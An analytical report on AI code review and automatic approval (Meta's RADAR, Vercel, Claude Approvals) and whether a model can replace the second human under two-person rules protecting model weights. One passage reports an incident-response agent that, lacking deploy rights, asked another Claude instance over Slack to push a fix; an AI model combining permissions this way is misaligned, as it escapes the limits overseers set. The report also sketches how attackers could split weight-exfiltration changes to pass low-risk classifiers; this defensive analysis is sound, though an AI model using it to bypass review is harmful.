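Most developers think AI reviewers help them read changes faster. It is less clear that approvals arrive sooner as a result, since most of the wait usually comes before the second reviewer starts reading. The measured results point in both directions, partly because the number of changes has grown along with the use of the tools. (Automatic approval can remove the wait altogether, but only by removing the person.)

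### Faster reading, but no easier to keep up

Newman and colleagues asked developers about speed and workload. They first held 50-minute interviews with 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then based a survey on the main themes and sent it to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code at the company. Some of the 2,590 respondents answered questions about how AI had affected their own reviewing. Of these, 68 per cent thought it had made their reviewing faster and 11 per cent thought it had made it slower. They were more positive about quality, with 78 per cent thinking it had improved and 4 per cent thinking it had got worse.

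Newman and colleagues then tested whether people who used AI more had less trouble keeping up with the changes waiting for them. They used four measures: whether and how often a developer had used AI for review, and whether and how often the developer had seen AI-generated comments on changes under review. None of the four was associated with less difficulty. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't. Across the survey, 56 per cent said keeping up had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22 per cent said it had become easier.

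This doesn't show that the tools failed, because heavy workloads may lead people to use them. Suppose one reviewer gets 10 changes a week and reads each in 20 minutes without AI, while a busier one gets 30 and reads each in 15 minutes with AI. The busier reviewer spends 7.5 hours a week on review and the other about 3.3, so a survey would find that AI users spend more time on review. But at 20 minutes each, the 30 changes would have taken 10 hours without AI, so the tool saved the busier reviewer 2.5 hours.

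The interviews suggest that the volume of changes may have led developers to adopt AI reviewers. One developer had written a review agent because changes were arriving so fast that reviewing them could have filled eight hours a day. Newman and colleagues also think volume probably drives adoption, but they say their correlations cannot establish causation.

Another weakness of comparing individuals is that colleagues often share a queue. If half a team starts reading faster, the other half has less left to review, so the difference between users and non-users shrinks even though everyone is better off.

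Still, if AI review had removed most of the burden, the survey would probably show some sign of this among the people who used it most. The survey is decent evidence against a very large benefit and weak evidence against a modest one. It also supports Newman and colleagues' more limited conclusion that AI review is not enough by itself to solve the problem.

### Measured times

Repository records are less subjective than a survey, but they seldom isolate the wait for approval. Most studies time a change from opening to merging or closing, which includes the author's rework and any delay after approval. Even the time to first approval can mislead, because authors often open a change before it is ready. At the fintech start-up that *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes, that interval includes time the author spent finishing the code. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review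 Process* (2025) divides the review process more helpfully into submission, evaluation, modification and waiting. It also reports that developers spend a significant part of their review time refining and correcting code, which faster reading does not shorten.

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024), an early industrial study, found that changes took longer to close after three software projects at Beko, a home appliance maker, adopted an AI review tool built on GPT-4. The mean time to close a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes for the 2,767 changes before the tool to 8 hours 20 minutes for the 1,568 after it, but the time rose in some projects and fell in others.

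| Project | Mean time to close, before | After | Human comments per change, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online sales portal | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| AI solutions hub | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The simplest explanation for the overall increase is that the tool gave authors more to do. It left an average of 3.65 comments on each change, about twelve times as many as people did, and authors marked roughly three-quarters of them as resolved. One developer complained that each fix triggered another, often redundant, review. During the study, Beko also began requiring authors to label how they had handled every comment before they could close a change, so some of the extra time may come from that rule and not from the reviews.

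The study has no comparison group. Much of its data comes from the summer, when many of Beko's developers were on holiday, and Cihan and colleagues warn that this may have affected the results. The overall mean also depends on how many changes each project contributed, because the slowest project took several times as long as the others. I would put more weight on the figures for individual projects than on the overall mean.

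In the one project that got faster, human comments fell by almost four-fifths. The tool may have caught the problems that people used to raise, or people may have reviewed less carefully. We can't tell which from closing times. The same doubt applies to the faster merging that He and colleagues recorded. If a shorter wait comes from less checking, it is not much of an improvement to a security control.

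Current tools filter their findings more strictly than Beko's did, so they may well create less rework. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) provides newer evidence from open-source projects on GitHub. It compares 689 maintainers (people who look after a project and decide what to merge) who started using Copilot's reviewer with 1,902 who did not, using monthly data from March 2024 to February 2026 and, like the study by He and colleagues, a staggered difference-in-differences design.

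After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more changes and handled about 14 per cent more comments per change. Submissions from people jumped in the first month, then declined and eventually fell below the comparison group's level. Submissions from bots kept rising. Most of these bots were older, rule-based ones that do routine jobs, not coding agents.

Xu and colleagues also looked at how quickly changes merged. At any given moment, an open change written by a person was 4.2 per cent more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it. If that chance stayed constant over time, the average wait would be about 4 per cent shorter. Changes written by bots were 21.5 per cent less likely to merge at any given moment if Copilot had reviewed them. On the same assumption, their average wait would be about 27 per cent longer.

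The bot result is hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues compared both groups with all changes that Copilot had not reviewed, whether a person or a bot wrote them. Bots' changes may merge at a different pace from people's. Not every change in these projects got a Copilot review, so the choice of which changes to send to Copilot could also affect the results.

The advantage was larger in a second analysis that accounted for size. For a change of average size, a Copilot review was associated with a 15.7 per cent higher chance of merging at any given moment. Doubling the number of added lines reduced this advantage by about 2 per cent. Xu and colleagues emphasise that the benefit weakens as changes grow, but at that rate a change would have to be more than 100 times the average size to eliminate it. Their results suggest that each change merges slightly faster, but that there are more changes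 to review.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports a much worse result from Faros AI, a company that sells analytics about software teams. Faros used data on 22,000 developers to compare each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. Median time in review rose by 441.5 per cent, to more than five times its earlier level, and changes merged without any review rose by 31.3 per cent.

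AI adoption here includes tools that write code, so the increase is weak evidence of what AI reviewers do on their own. The median would also rise if teams let their easiest changes skip review, because the changes left in the queue would be harder on average. Still, the figure makes it hard to believe that AI reviewers have generally kept pace with AI authors.

### A queue that refills

A simple queue shows how a faster reviewer can cut the wait dramatically, or not at all. Suppose that changes arrive at a rate of a per hour, and the second reviewer can complete m per hour. In the standard model of a single queue, the mean time from submission to approval, in hours, is

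W = 1 / (m − a)

If the second approver can complete 6 changes an hour and 5 arrive, the average time to approval, W, is 1 / (6 − 5) hours, or 60 minutes. He spends an average of 10 minutes reading each change, which waits the other 50 minutes behind other changes. If an AI reviewer raises his rate, m, to 7.2 changes an hour, he saves less than 2 minutes per change, but W falls to 1 / 2.2 hours, or about 27 minutes, because he also finishes the changes ahead of it in the queue sooner.

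Faster reading helps much more here than in the earlier 215-minute example, where halving the reading time saved only 10 minutes, because that example treated the wait as fixed. If the reviewer spends most of the wait working through other changes, small savings on each one add up.

But if arrivals then rise to 6.2 an hour, the wait, W, returns to 1 / (7.2 − 6.2) hours, or 60 minutes. The reviewer now approves 24 per cent more changes, but each waits as long as before. His list is also longer, because the average number of changes in the system, a × W, has risen from 5 to 6.2. He could truthfully say in a survey that AI has made him faster and that he finds it no easier to keep up.

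The tool still helps a lot in this case. Without it, 6.2 changes an hour would arrive for someone who can complete only 6, and the queue would grow without limit. The right comparison is with the wait the team would have had at the same volume without the tool, which a before-and-after study cannot observe.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Changes arrive at random, at a steady average rate. If authors all submit before lunch, waits are longer.
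- Review times vary randomly around their average, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones.
- One reviewer handles every change in order of arrival and does nothing else.
- Each arrival needs one review. A change that comes back after rework counts as a new arrival.
- The reviewer can complete more changes than arrive (m is greater than a), and the queue has had time to settle.

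The gain also depends heavily on how busy the reviewer is. If only 3 changes arrive an hour, the same tool cuts the wait from 20 minutes to about 14. It saves about 6 minutes instead of 33, even though it speeds up reading by the same amount.

Arrivals can rise simply because approvals are faster. Suppose ten researchers each need an hour to run an experiment and prepare the next change, and then can't continue until the reviewer approves it. Each submits one change every 1 + W hours, so together they submit

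a = 10 / (1 + W)

With a 60-minute wait, that gives the original 5 changes an hour. When m rises to 7.2, the researchers get approvals sooner and so submit their next changes sooner. Both equations hold at a wait of about 43 minutes and 5.8 changes an hour. This is a rough calculation, since a group of ten doesn't submit changes quite as randomly as the formula assumes.

So the wait falls by 17 minutes rather than 33, because the number of experiments rises from 40 to roughly 46 in an eight-hour day. A laboratory would probably be pleased with this, since it wanted a shorter wait so that it could run more experiments.

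An AI reviewer can also reduce arrivals by catching problems before the second reviewer sees them. If the original 5 arrivals an hour came from changes that needed 1.5 rounds of review on average, each change would spend a total of 90 minutes with the reviewer, not counting the author's rework. If the tool cut the average to 1.3 rounds, arrivals would fall to about 4.3 an hour and each round would take 36 minutes. The total would then fall to about 47 minutes, even if the reviewer read no faster.

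False alarms lengthen the wait. Beko's records give slight evidence that code authors fix some problems before a person comments. They made 88 edits after the tool had commented but before a person had, and 69 after a person had commented. The records do not show how many of the early fixes saved a round of review.

### Why more code does not mean as much more software

Review is one of several steps between writing code and using it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but releases by only about 30 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

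They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is close to zero, where the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

To see what it implies for review, let C be the amount of code written and R the amount of human review, both starting at 1. Giving them equal weight for simplicity, an elasticity of 0.25 means that output is

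Y = (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code written and review stays the same, output rises by about 21 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26 per cent, while doubling both code and review would double it. The estimate by Demirer and colleagues covers more steps than writing and reviewing code, so these figures only illustrate how much the slower step can matter.

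Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton have studied the same problem inside companies. Jellyfish, which supplied their data, announced a preliminary version of a study of 100,000 software engineers at 500 companies. According to Jellyfish, AI made coding faster and code quality did not seem to suffer, but business outcomes had not caught up. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, cite a job market paper by Chen and Stratton titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm: Bottlenecks in Software Production*.

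Slow review could explain those results, but so could slow testing, cautious release schedules or a shortage of features that customers want. An AI reviewer would help only with slow review. Jellyfish also has a commercial interest in the subject, although finding that its customers' spending on AI has yet to pay off would not obviously help its sales.

### When the reviewer is away

The second reviewer has his own work, meetings and sleep, but the queue formula assumes that he is always reviewing. The median developer surveyed by Newman and colleagues reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week, which is 15 to 25 per cent of a 40-hour week. A change can therefore wait for hours even when nothing is ahead of it in the queue.

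Suppose a researcher submits a change at 10:00, and the only colleague who may approve it is in meetings until 13:00. The colleague then reads it in 10 minutes and approves it at 13:10. An AI reviewer that raises his speed by the same 20 per cent as before would move the approval to about 13:08, saving less than 2 minutes of the 190-minute wait. Even if the colleague could read the change instantly, the researcher would still wait three hours.

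Reading speed matters again if other changes have piled up during the reviewer's meetings. At 5 arrivals an hour, 15 changes are waiting when he returns. If he completes 6 an hour, the queue shrinks by only one an hour, so he needs about 15 hours of continuous reviewing to clear it. At 7.2 an hour, he needs about 7 hours.

In ordinary software teams, much of the wait for approval seems to come from the reviewer's absence. Cihan and colleagues cite median approval times of under four hours at Google as a whole, but between 14.7 and 20.8 hours in studies of particular products and companies, including Android, Bing and Microsoft Office. Hardly any change takes 15 hours to read. At WirelessCar, developers told Aðalsteinsson and colleagues that some changes sat unreviewed for long periods until someone repeatedly reminded the reviewer.

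Waiting for an AI reviewer to finish can also delay approval by more than the 20 minutes the review takes. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that people should wait until a change had been through its automated reviews, since it might go through ten revisions before then. Waiting saves the human reviewer's time, but a reviewer who was free at 10:00 may be in meetings when the tool finishes at 10:20.

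Secure research environments have few eligible reviewers, so they are probably closer to the absent-reviewer case than to the busy queue. Developers told Newman and colleagues that reviews would go faster if managers assigned more people or hours to them, or gave reviewers more credit for the work. Unlike software that reads code, these measures increase the time that reviewers are available.

An AI reviewer can save a lot of time by preventing a second round of review in a team with only one eligible reviewer. If that reviewer looks at changes once a day, at 16:00, a researcher who gets a correction on Monday has to wait until Tuesday for approval. If an AI reviewer finds the same problem on Monday morning and she fixes it before 16:00, she can get approval that day.

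## Can a model's approval replace the second person's?

With automatic approval, software approves a change under a written policy, so no one has to wait for a colleague. Companies that have tried it report good results for routine code, where the main danger is an honest mistake. Those results don't carry over to a two-person rule that protects model weights, and the standards closest to this question expect both approvers to be human.

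### How Meta's RADAR approves a change

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves and merges some of Meta's code changes with no person involved. Meta built it because code was arriving faster than people could review it. In a year, changes per developer rose by 51 per cent, mostly because of coding agents, and the changes that people merged roughly doubled in length. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

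RADAR first sorts each change by its source, which determines the checks that apply. The most lenient route is for deterministic code transformations. These are programs that make the same mechanical edit in many places, such as replacing an old function call with a new one, without using a language model. Engineers vet the transformation once, and RADAR then accepts every change the transformation produces. This is sensible, since a reviewer would learn little from checking the same edit repeatedly. But security depends on that one vetting and on whatever stops someone from altering the transformation afterwards.

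The output of a transformation that uses a language model can vary, so RADAR checks each change separately. It also separately checks each change from Meta's coding agent, RACER, which works from runbooks (stored prompts for particular jobs, such as deleting unused code). A runbook qualifies only if, over the previous 60 days, it has merged a minimum number of changes, caused no production incidents, and had few reverts and few rejections by people. Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can produce in a day, and permanently bars some that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas.

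People qualify by their role or their record of recent changes. They must also belong to an on-call rotation, the roster of engineers who respond when something breaks. Interns need at least 60 days at the company.

No matter who or what wrote a change, RADAR excludes open-source code, code that already requires additional reviews, and code under the financial controls of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting. When a person wrote the change, RADAR also checks it against lists of forbidden phrases and files.

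A machine-learning model then gives each eligible change a risk score and ranks it against others. A threshold of P20 means only the safest 20 per cent pass.

| Source of the change | What Meta checks in advance | Usual risk threshold | Human review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic transformation | The transformation, once | None | None |
| Transformation that uses a language model | Its configuration | P20 | None if it passes, but a person can reject it before it merges |
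| Agent runbook | Its record over 60 days | P20, or P50 with a strong record | None if it passes, but a person can reject it before it merges |
| Person | Role, experience and on-call duty | P5 | Deferred, or waived under stricter criteria |

Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. One has loosened its threshold for bots so much that it has almost no effect, and relies on the language model instead.

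The language model reads the code and classifies each edit. Safe signals include reorganising code without changing its behaviour, deleting unused code, and adding logging, tests or documentation. Risk signals include logic errors, large structural changes and security flaws such as exposed passwords. A change passes only if every edit falls into a safe category and the model gives a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10. Any risk signal sends the change to a person.

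A score of 8 is a cut-off with no known error rate, because Adams and colleagues do not report how often changes with that score cause trouble. It does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the change is safe.

The change must also pass automated validation, which consists of builds and tests that give the same result every time. An agent's change then merges after a delay, during which a person can reject it. A person who wrote a change can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it later, which is called deferred review. If the change also meets stricter criteria, which Adams and colleagues do not list, RADAR waives human review entirely. The author can still choose to wait for a colleague's review.

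Deferred review suits changes whose effects a company can undo. A colleague who finds a bug on Thursday can reverse Tuesday's change, but if that change sent model weights to an outside server, he can only discover the theft. Deferred review might still deter an insider who expects to be caught, but it cannot stop someone who has stolen an employee's account and doesn't care what happens to her.

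### What Meta's results can tell us

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Their median review time, including the wait, was 35 per cent shorter than for changes that people reviewed.

These results do not show that RADAR is fifty times safer than a human reviewer, because Meta selected the changes for their low risk. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 per cent of changes would then cause 40 per cent of the incidents. A flagged change would be

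(0.60 / 0.10) ÷ (0.40 / 0.90) = 13.5

times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even if the same people reviewed both. RADAR's usual thresholds are much stricter than this, and it adds exclusions and a language model's veto, so selection could account for most or all of the difference. A fair test would take changes that had passed every check and send a random half of them to human reviewers. Meta did not do this, and Adams and colleagues call their results observational.

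The rates may also make RADAR look slightly better than it is, because they are shares of all the changes it reviewed. It merged only 62 per cent of those, and a change that never merges can't be reverted. If none of the others merged by another route, and the comparison rate covers only merged changes, then counting only merged changes would put RADAR's revert rate at about 54 per cent of the rate elsewhere and its incident rate at about one thirty-first of the rate elsewhere. People probably merged many of the others, so the correction should be smaller.

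During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60 per cent. Adams and colleagues say that safety did not get worse. But the revert and incident rates they give for this comparison combine changes from before and after the switch, so an increase afterwards might not show.

Incident and revert rates are also poor measures of sabotage, since they miss unnoticed attacks. The risk score has the same limitation, because Meta designed it mainly to predict production incidents, which a quiet theft of weights would not cause.

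Adams and colleagues also claim that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". A duration cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so they must mean something else. If changes reviewed by people took 330 per cent longer than those RADAR handled, they took 4.3 times as long, and the reduction was about 77 per cent. If they took 3.3 times as long, the reduction was about 70 per cent. Either would be a big improvement, although low-risk changes may have closed sooner than others even before RADAR existed. Review time fell by 35 per cent, which is surprisingly little for a system that often removes the wait for a person, and Adams and colleagues do not explain why.

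### A closer comparison at Vercel

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web hosting company Vercel, comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. Vercel has a language model label each change to one large repository as high or low risk. A human must approve high-risk changes, including any that affect authentication, payments or security, as well as changes to more than about a hundred files or to files with designated owners. An agent approves the rest, but authors can still ask a colleague to review them.

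Of the changes labeled low-risk, 671 merged without human review, and Vercel reverted none of them. People chose to review another 513, and Vercel reverted two of those.

Both groups had the same label, but people may have chosen to review the changes that worried them most. Two reverts are also too few to show a difference between the groups. If review made no difference and the reverts fell at random among the 1,184 changes, both would land in the reviewed group about 19 per cent of the time. Vercel sells developer tools and has its own coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

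Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes is unlikely to exceed 0.6 per cent. That is reassuring for a website, where the company can undo a bad change within minutes. It would be a weak guarantee for code near model weights. As a rule of thumb, if n changes in a row turn out to be harmless, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of harmful ones is about

3 / n

To show that fewer than one change in 100,000 is harmful, a laboratory would need about 300,000 harmless changes in a row, nearly as many as RADAR has merged in total. It would also need to be sure that it would have noticed any harmful change.

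### What Claude Approvals lets a team decide

Anthropic released Claude Approvals in beta in November 2026, as part of Claude Ship. A team writes a policy in plain language and stores it as a file in the repository. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and require human sign-off for others. It can also use the findings of Anthropic's Code Review tool. Help Net Security reports that teams can add their own plain-language classifiers. A laboratory might write one that checks whether a change alters where a job saves its files, which would address the checkpoint example.

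A change can go from submission to merge without a person touching it if GitHub's automatic merging is on and the policy is permissive, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

Claude Approvals becomes active once the policy file is in the repository's default branch, which is normally the shared version of the code. If Claude also applies only that version of the policy, an author cannot weaken the rules in the same change she wants approved and would have to merge the weaker policy first. Teams should require human approval for every edit to the policy file, because anyone who can edit it alone can get Claude to approve her later changes.

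Teams can also make mistakes when they write approval rules in ordinary language. For example, a team might let Claude approve all documentation changes and forget that some text files in the repository are instructions for coding agents. An edit to one of those files could affect every change the agents write afterwards.

*Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026), an article produced with AI assistance, reports that Anthropic sorts its own changes into risk groups, which may need zero, one or two human reviewers. It also reports that customers can specify whether a change's author counts towards the number of human approvals. If the author counts, a policy that requires one human approval may need no other person, even if Claude's approval brings the total to two.

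Anthropic recommends that most customers begin in observe-only mode, in which Claude reports what it would have decided but approves nothing. This lets a team compare Claude's decisions with its reviewers'. The comparison will mostly reveal disagreements about ordinary changes, because a few weeks of normal work are unlikely to include an attack.

Anthropic's evidence comes from the team that builds Claude Code, its coding agent. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40 per cent. The Tech Portal notes that nobody has independently checked these figures. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40 per cent, total reverts would have risen by 20 per cent. The figures also do not separate changes Claude approved alone from those a person approved. In the launch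 post quoted by ITPro, Anthropic describes Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process", so other parts of that process may have contributed to the lower revert rate.

Claude Ship works only with GitHub repositories. It is not available to organisations that have arranged for Anthropic to retain none of their data, or to those that manage their own encryption keys. A laboratory with valuable weights might well want one of those protections, and then it could not use Claude Ship for its most sensitive code.

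### Who counts as the second party?

SLSA, a framework of security levels for producing software, has the clearest rule against replacing the second person's approval with a model's. For Level 4, the highest level for source code, SLSA's *Source* requirements state that changes to protected branches "MUST be agreed to by two or more trusted persons". They define a trusted person as "A human who is authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes". Whoever wrote the change can count as one of the two people.

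Code written by an agent needs two human reviewers if the agent submits it under its own identity, but only one if a researcher submits it under her own name. A laboratory could therefore halve the number of reviewers by having people submit their agents' work as their own, even if those people had barely looked at it.

SLSA also requires people to review the final version of a change. If a tool such as Anthropic's PR Steward edits the code after a colleague has approved it, someone has to review those edits too. SLSA's *Source* guidance gives automated testing as an example of a control added to the requirements, so a passing test does not replace a person's review.

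SLSA lets an organisation designate a "trusted robot" and give it a "perpetual exception" to a policy, which may let it merge changes that two people have not reviewed. The examples are bots that move code between repositories, and Dependabot, which updates a project's outside packages. The exception appears under the heading "Trusted Robot Contributions", so it seems to cover changes that the robot makes, not its approval of someone else's work. A company could read the exception more broadly, but it would then be exempting the changes the robot approves from two-party review, and could not claim that the robot was the second party.

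Some AI reviewers may not qualify as trusted robots under SLSA, which requires that no one can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. Copilot might fail this test because, according to GitHub's documentation, authors can edit the instructions it uses to review their own changes, although those instructions are arguably not part of its codebase.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, is less explicit. Its control on dual authorization, as the SL5 draft reproduces it, does not mention AI reviewers. But it refers to "individuals", which normally means people, and its advice on rotating the duty makes much more sense for people than for software. A company that counted a model as one of the two would be interpreting the wording too loosely. RAND's level 3 recommendation is even harder to read as allowing a model, because it refers to two people.

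Rules for financial and payment systems raise the related issue of separation of duties, the principle that whoever makes a change should not be able to put it into effect alone. Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review". On this view, an organisation must authorise, document, test and approve its changes consistently, but software can do the approving. Vercel says it stayed compliant with SOC 2, a framework for auditing a service provider's controls, throughout its trial.

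Vercel may be right about SOC 2, but it does not mention Sarbanes-Oxley or PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. It also has a person review changes that affect payments, and Meta keeps Sarbanes-Oxley code out of RADAR. These precautions suggest that neither company wanted to rely on automatic approval for this code, though they don't prove that either set of rules prohibits it. If a rule doesn't specify whether software can approve changes, the company has to persuade its auditor that the process still separates the two duties. Automatic approval cannot satisfy a rule that requires a human, as SLSA's does.

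Anthropic sells an agent that approves changes, but it takes a stricter view than Vercel. In its training material for engineering teams, Anthropic writes, "Separation of duties holds only if branch protection requires a person's approval." It also advises teams to turn off any way of bypassing the rule.

GitHub lets a customer's administrators decide whether Copilot's approvals count across a whole company, in one organisation within it or in a single repository, and which files Copilot can approve. Whether a laboratory has a two-person rule can therefore depend on a setting that one administrator controls. A careful laboratory would also require two people to change that setting.

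Teams that want to keep a human approver can also require approval from a specific group. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for changes to authentication files. The group's members need to be people, as do files' designated owners.

GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* describes two restrictions. One prevents authors from approving their own changes, and the other prevents approval by anyone who has added edits. Together they would stop an agent from fixing a change and then approving it from the same account. But one agent could still fix a change and another approve it from a separate account, even if both ran on the same model and were likely to make the same mistakes.

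### The case for approving routine changes automatically

Human review of routine changes often seems to accomplish little. Before Vercel's trial, people approved over half of the changes without a comment, and 18 per cent in under five minutes. This resembles the silent approvals He and colleagues found at another company. A reviewer can read a short change properly in five minutes, but requiring approval does not guarantee that the reviewer reads it.

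People also approve bad changes. During Vercel's trial, only one rollback involved an incident, and a person had approved that change after the model labelled it high risk. At Meta, experts examined the incidents that followed RADAR's reviews. Adams and colleagues seem to say, in a rather unclear footnote, that human reviewers would not have caught any of them.

Reading every routine change also takes a lot of time. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 27,600 hours to review the changes that RADAR merged, or roughly 15 years of full-time work for one person. Much of that time would have gone to nearly identical edits.

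Removing routine changes from the queue also speeds up approval of those that still need a person. In the earlier example, 5 changes an hour arrive for a reviewer who can complete 6, and the average time to approval is 60 minutes. If software approves 2 of the 5, the average for the other 3 might seem to fall to 1 / (6 − 3) hours, or 20 minutes.

But the routine changes were probably the quickest to read. Suppose they took 5 minutes each and the harder changes take about 13. The reviewer can then complete only 4.5 of the harder changes an hour, and the average time to approval is about 1 / (4.5 − 3) hours, or 40 minutes, which is still a third less than before. The routine changes no longer wait for him.

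Vercel reports a larger improvement. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5, and the time to a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. The share of high-risk reviews that raised security concerns rose from 6.3 per cent to 27.2 per cent. Reviewers may have read more carefully because they had more time. The model's warning on each high-risk change may also have prompted them to look for security problems. Vercel's figures do not separate the two explanations.

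Automatic approval can also leave a better record. Vercel found that 52 per cent of its human approvals had no documentation, whereas its model gives a reason and quotes the relevant code for every change. According to Clinton, Anthropic logs the reasoning behind each automated approval, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. He also says that entire codebases at Anthropic still have strict human approval processes. This arrangement is a sensible way to limit ordinary mistakes, but checking a sample after merging, like deferred review, comes too late if the harm is irreversible.

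### The case for a person on every change

If changes that the software labels low risk skip human review, an attacker only has to design a change that gets that label. Requiring a person's approval as well means the attacker also has to get the change past a colleague, and even an inattentive one might ask why a data loader needs to write to a shared folder.

RADAR's safe categories show how an attacker might exploit such a policy. They include added logging, which is harmless in most software. But an insider could split RAND's example of theft through the "loss" into two changes, adding a new loss function one week and a line that logs its value the next. The logging line would look routine on its own. Meta did not design RADAR to protect weights and may well block the files involved, but a laboratory that copied its categories would have to remove the one for logging.

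Vercel's classifier has a similar problem, because it labels a change low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. This saves reviewers time on harmless website edits. But for code near the weights, an attacker who hid the evidence well would get the low-risk label.

A safer policy would use what the code can reach to decide whether a person must approve a change. A spelling correction on a web page that never runs near the weights could merge automatically, even if the author is malicious, but a one-line edit to a training job would need a person's approval, however harmless it looks. Software could still approve many changes, but this policy would help a researcher who edits a fine-tuning experiment every hour less, because nearly all of her changes run near the weights.

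Agents can also combine permissions that a company meant to keep separate. Clinton describes an incident-response agent at Anthropic that could investigate problems but not deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it contacted a Claude instance that could write code over Slack, on its own initiative, and asked it to push the fix. Human review caught this. If a third agent had been the reviewer, it might have approved a fix that looked correct, and no person would have been involved.

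Reviewers learn how a system works by reading changes to it, including dull ones, so over time they learn less if a model approves changes for them. Adams and colleagues think that RADAR's gains currently outweigh the lost learning, but may stop doing so as it covers more changes. A second reviewer who sees only a few changes to the training code each month may no longer know what a normal one looks like, and so be worse at spotting an abnormal one.

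These arguments are much stronger for some code than for the rest. Having a person read every change at a company like Meta would be very expensive and would probably stop few attacks. It costs far less to do this only for a small interface in front of the weights, where a mistake could be irreversible. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* draws a similar line. It leaves style, tests and many bugs to Claude but calls for human experts on "trust boundaries and security-sensitive code", and it predicts that the balance will change as models improve.

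Better models should justify more automatic approval where review is meant to catch mistakes, because they will make fewer mistakes than today's models and perhaps fewer than people. The case is weaker under a two-person rule, because letting a model approve a change removes the second person, however accurate the model is.

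## Do people review less carefully when a model has gone first?

A human approver adds protection only if they examine the code. Once an AI reviewer has commented on a change, the approver may read the flagged lines closely and skim the rest. The best experiment on this question found signs of this behavior, but it was small and used a model from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current tools.

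### An experiment with planted defects

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience review short programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list. The researchers used six programs, each in a Java and a Python version, and planted 48 defects across the twelve versions. Some were logic errors, such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16, but most were problems of structure or documentation.

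The researchers compared 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

- The developer reviewed the program with no AI help.
- The developer started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add others.
- The developer started from a review that named every planted defect. The researchers wrote it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was automatic.

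| Average per review, unless stated | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Review naming every planted defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted defects in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |
| Different lines that all 24 reviews commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
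| Total time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Developer's confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

According to Tufano and colleagues, developers kept 89 per cent of GPT-4's findings on average. The averages in the table work out at 81 per cent, so the higher figure may be an average of each review's own percentage. Keeping these findings made the final reviews longer, but most of what GPT-4 added was minor. Two outside developers rated the issues for severity from 1 to 3, giving averages of 2.2 for the planted defects, 1.8 for the other issues that unaided reviewers found, and 1.6 for GPT-4's other issues.

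The GPT-4 review also influenced where people looked. Each developer commented on about the same amount of code in all three conditions, but those who started from GPT-4's comments tended to choose the same lines. On the Java number converter, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, while three reviewers with GPT-4's comments raised only three. An attacker who can run the same tool could therefore guess where the reviewer is likely to look.

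Some of this clustering was inevitable, since people who keep the same comments will comment on the same lines. The planted defects are better evidence that the developers searched less. GPT-4's reviews identified 42 per cent of these defects on average, and developers who started from those reviews finished with about 50 per cent. If they had kept GPT-4's correct findings and then searched as well as an unaided reviewer, they would have finished with between about 50 and about 92 per cent. The lower figure applies if GPT-4 identified only defects they would have found anyway, and the higher figure applies if it identified only defects they would have missed. The actual result is at the bottom of that range.

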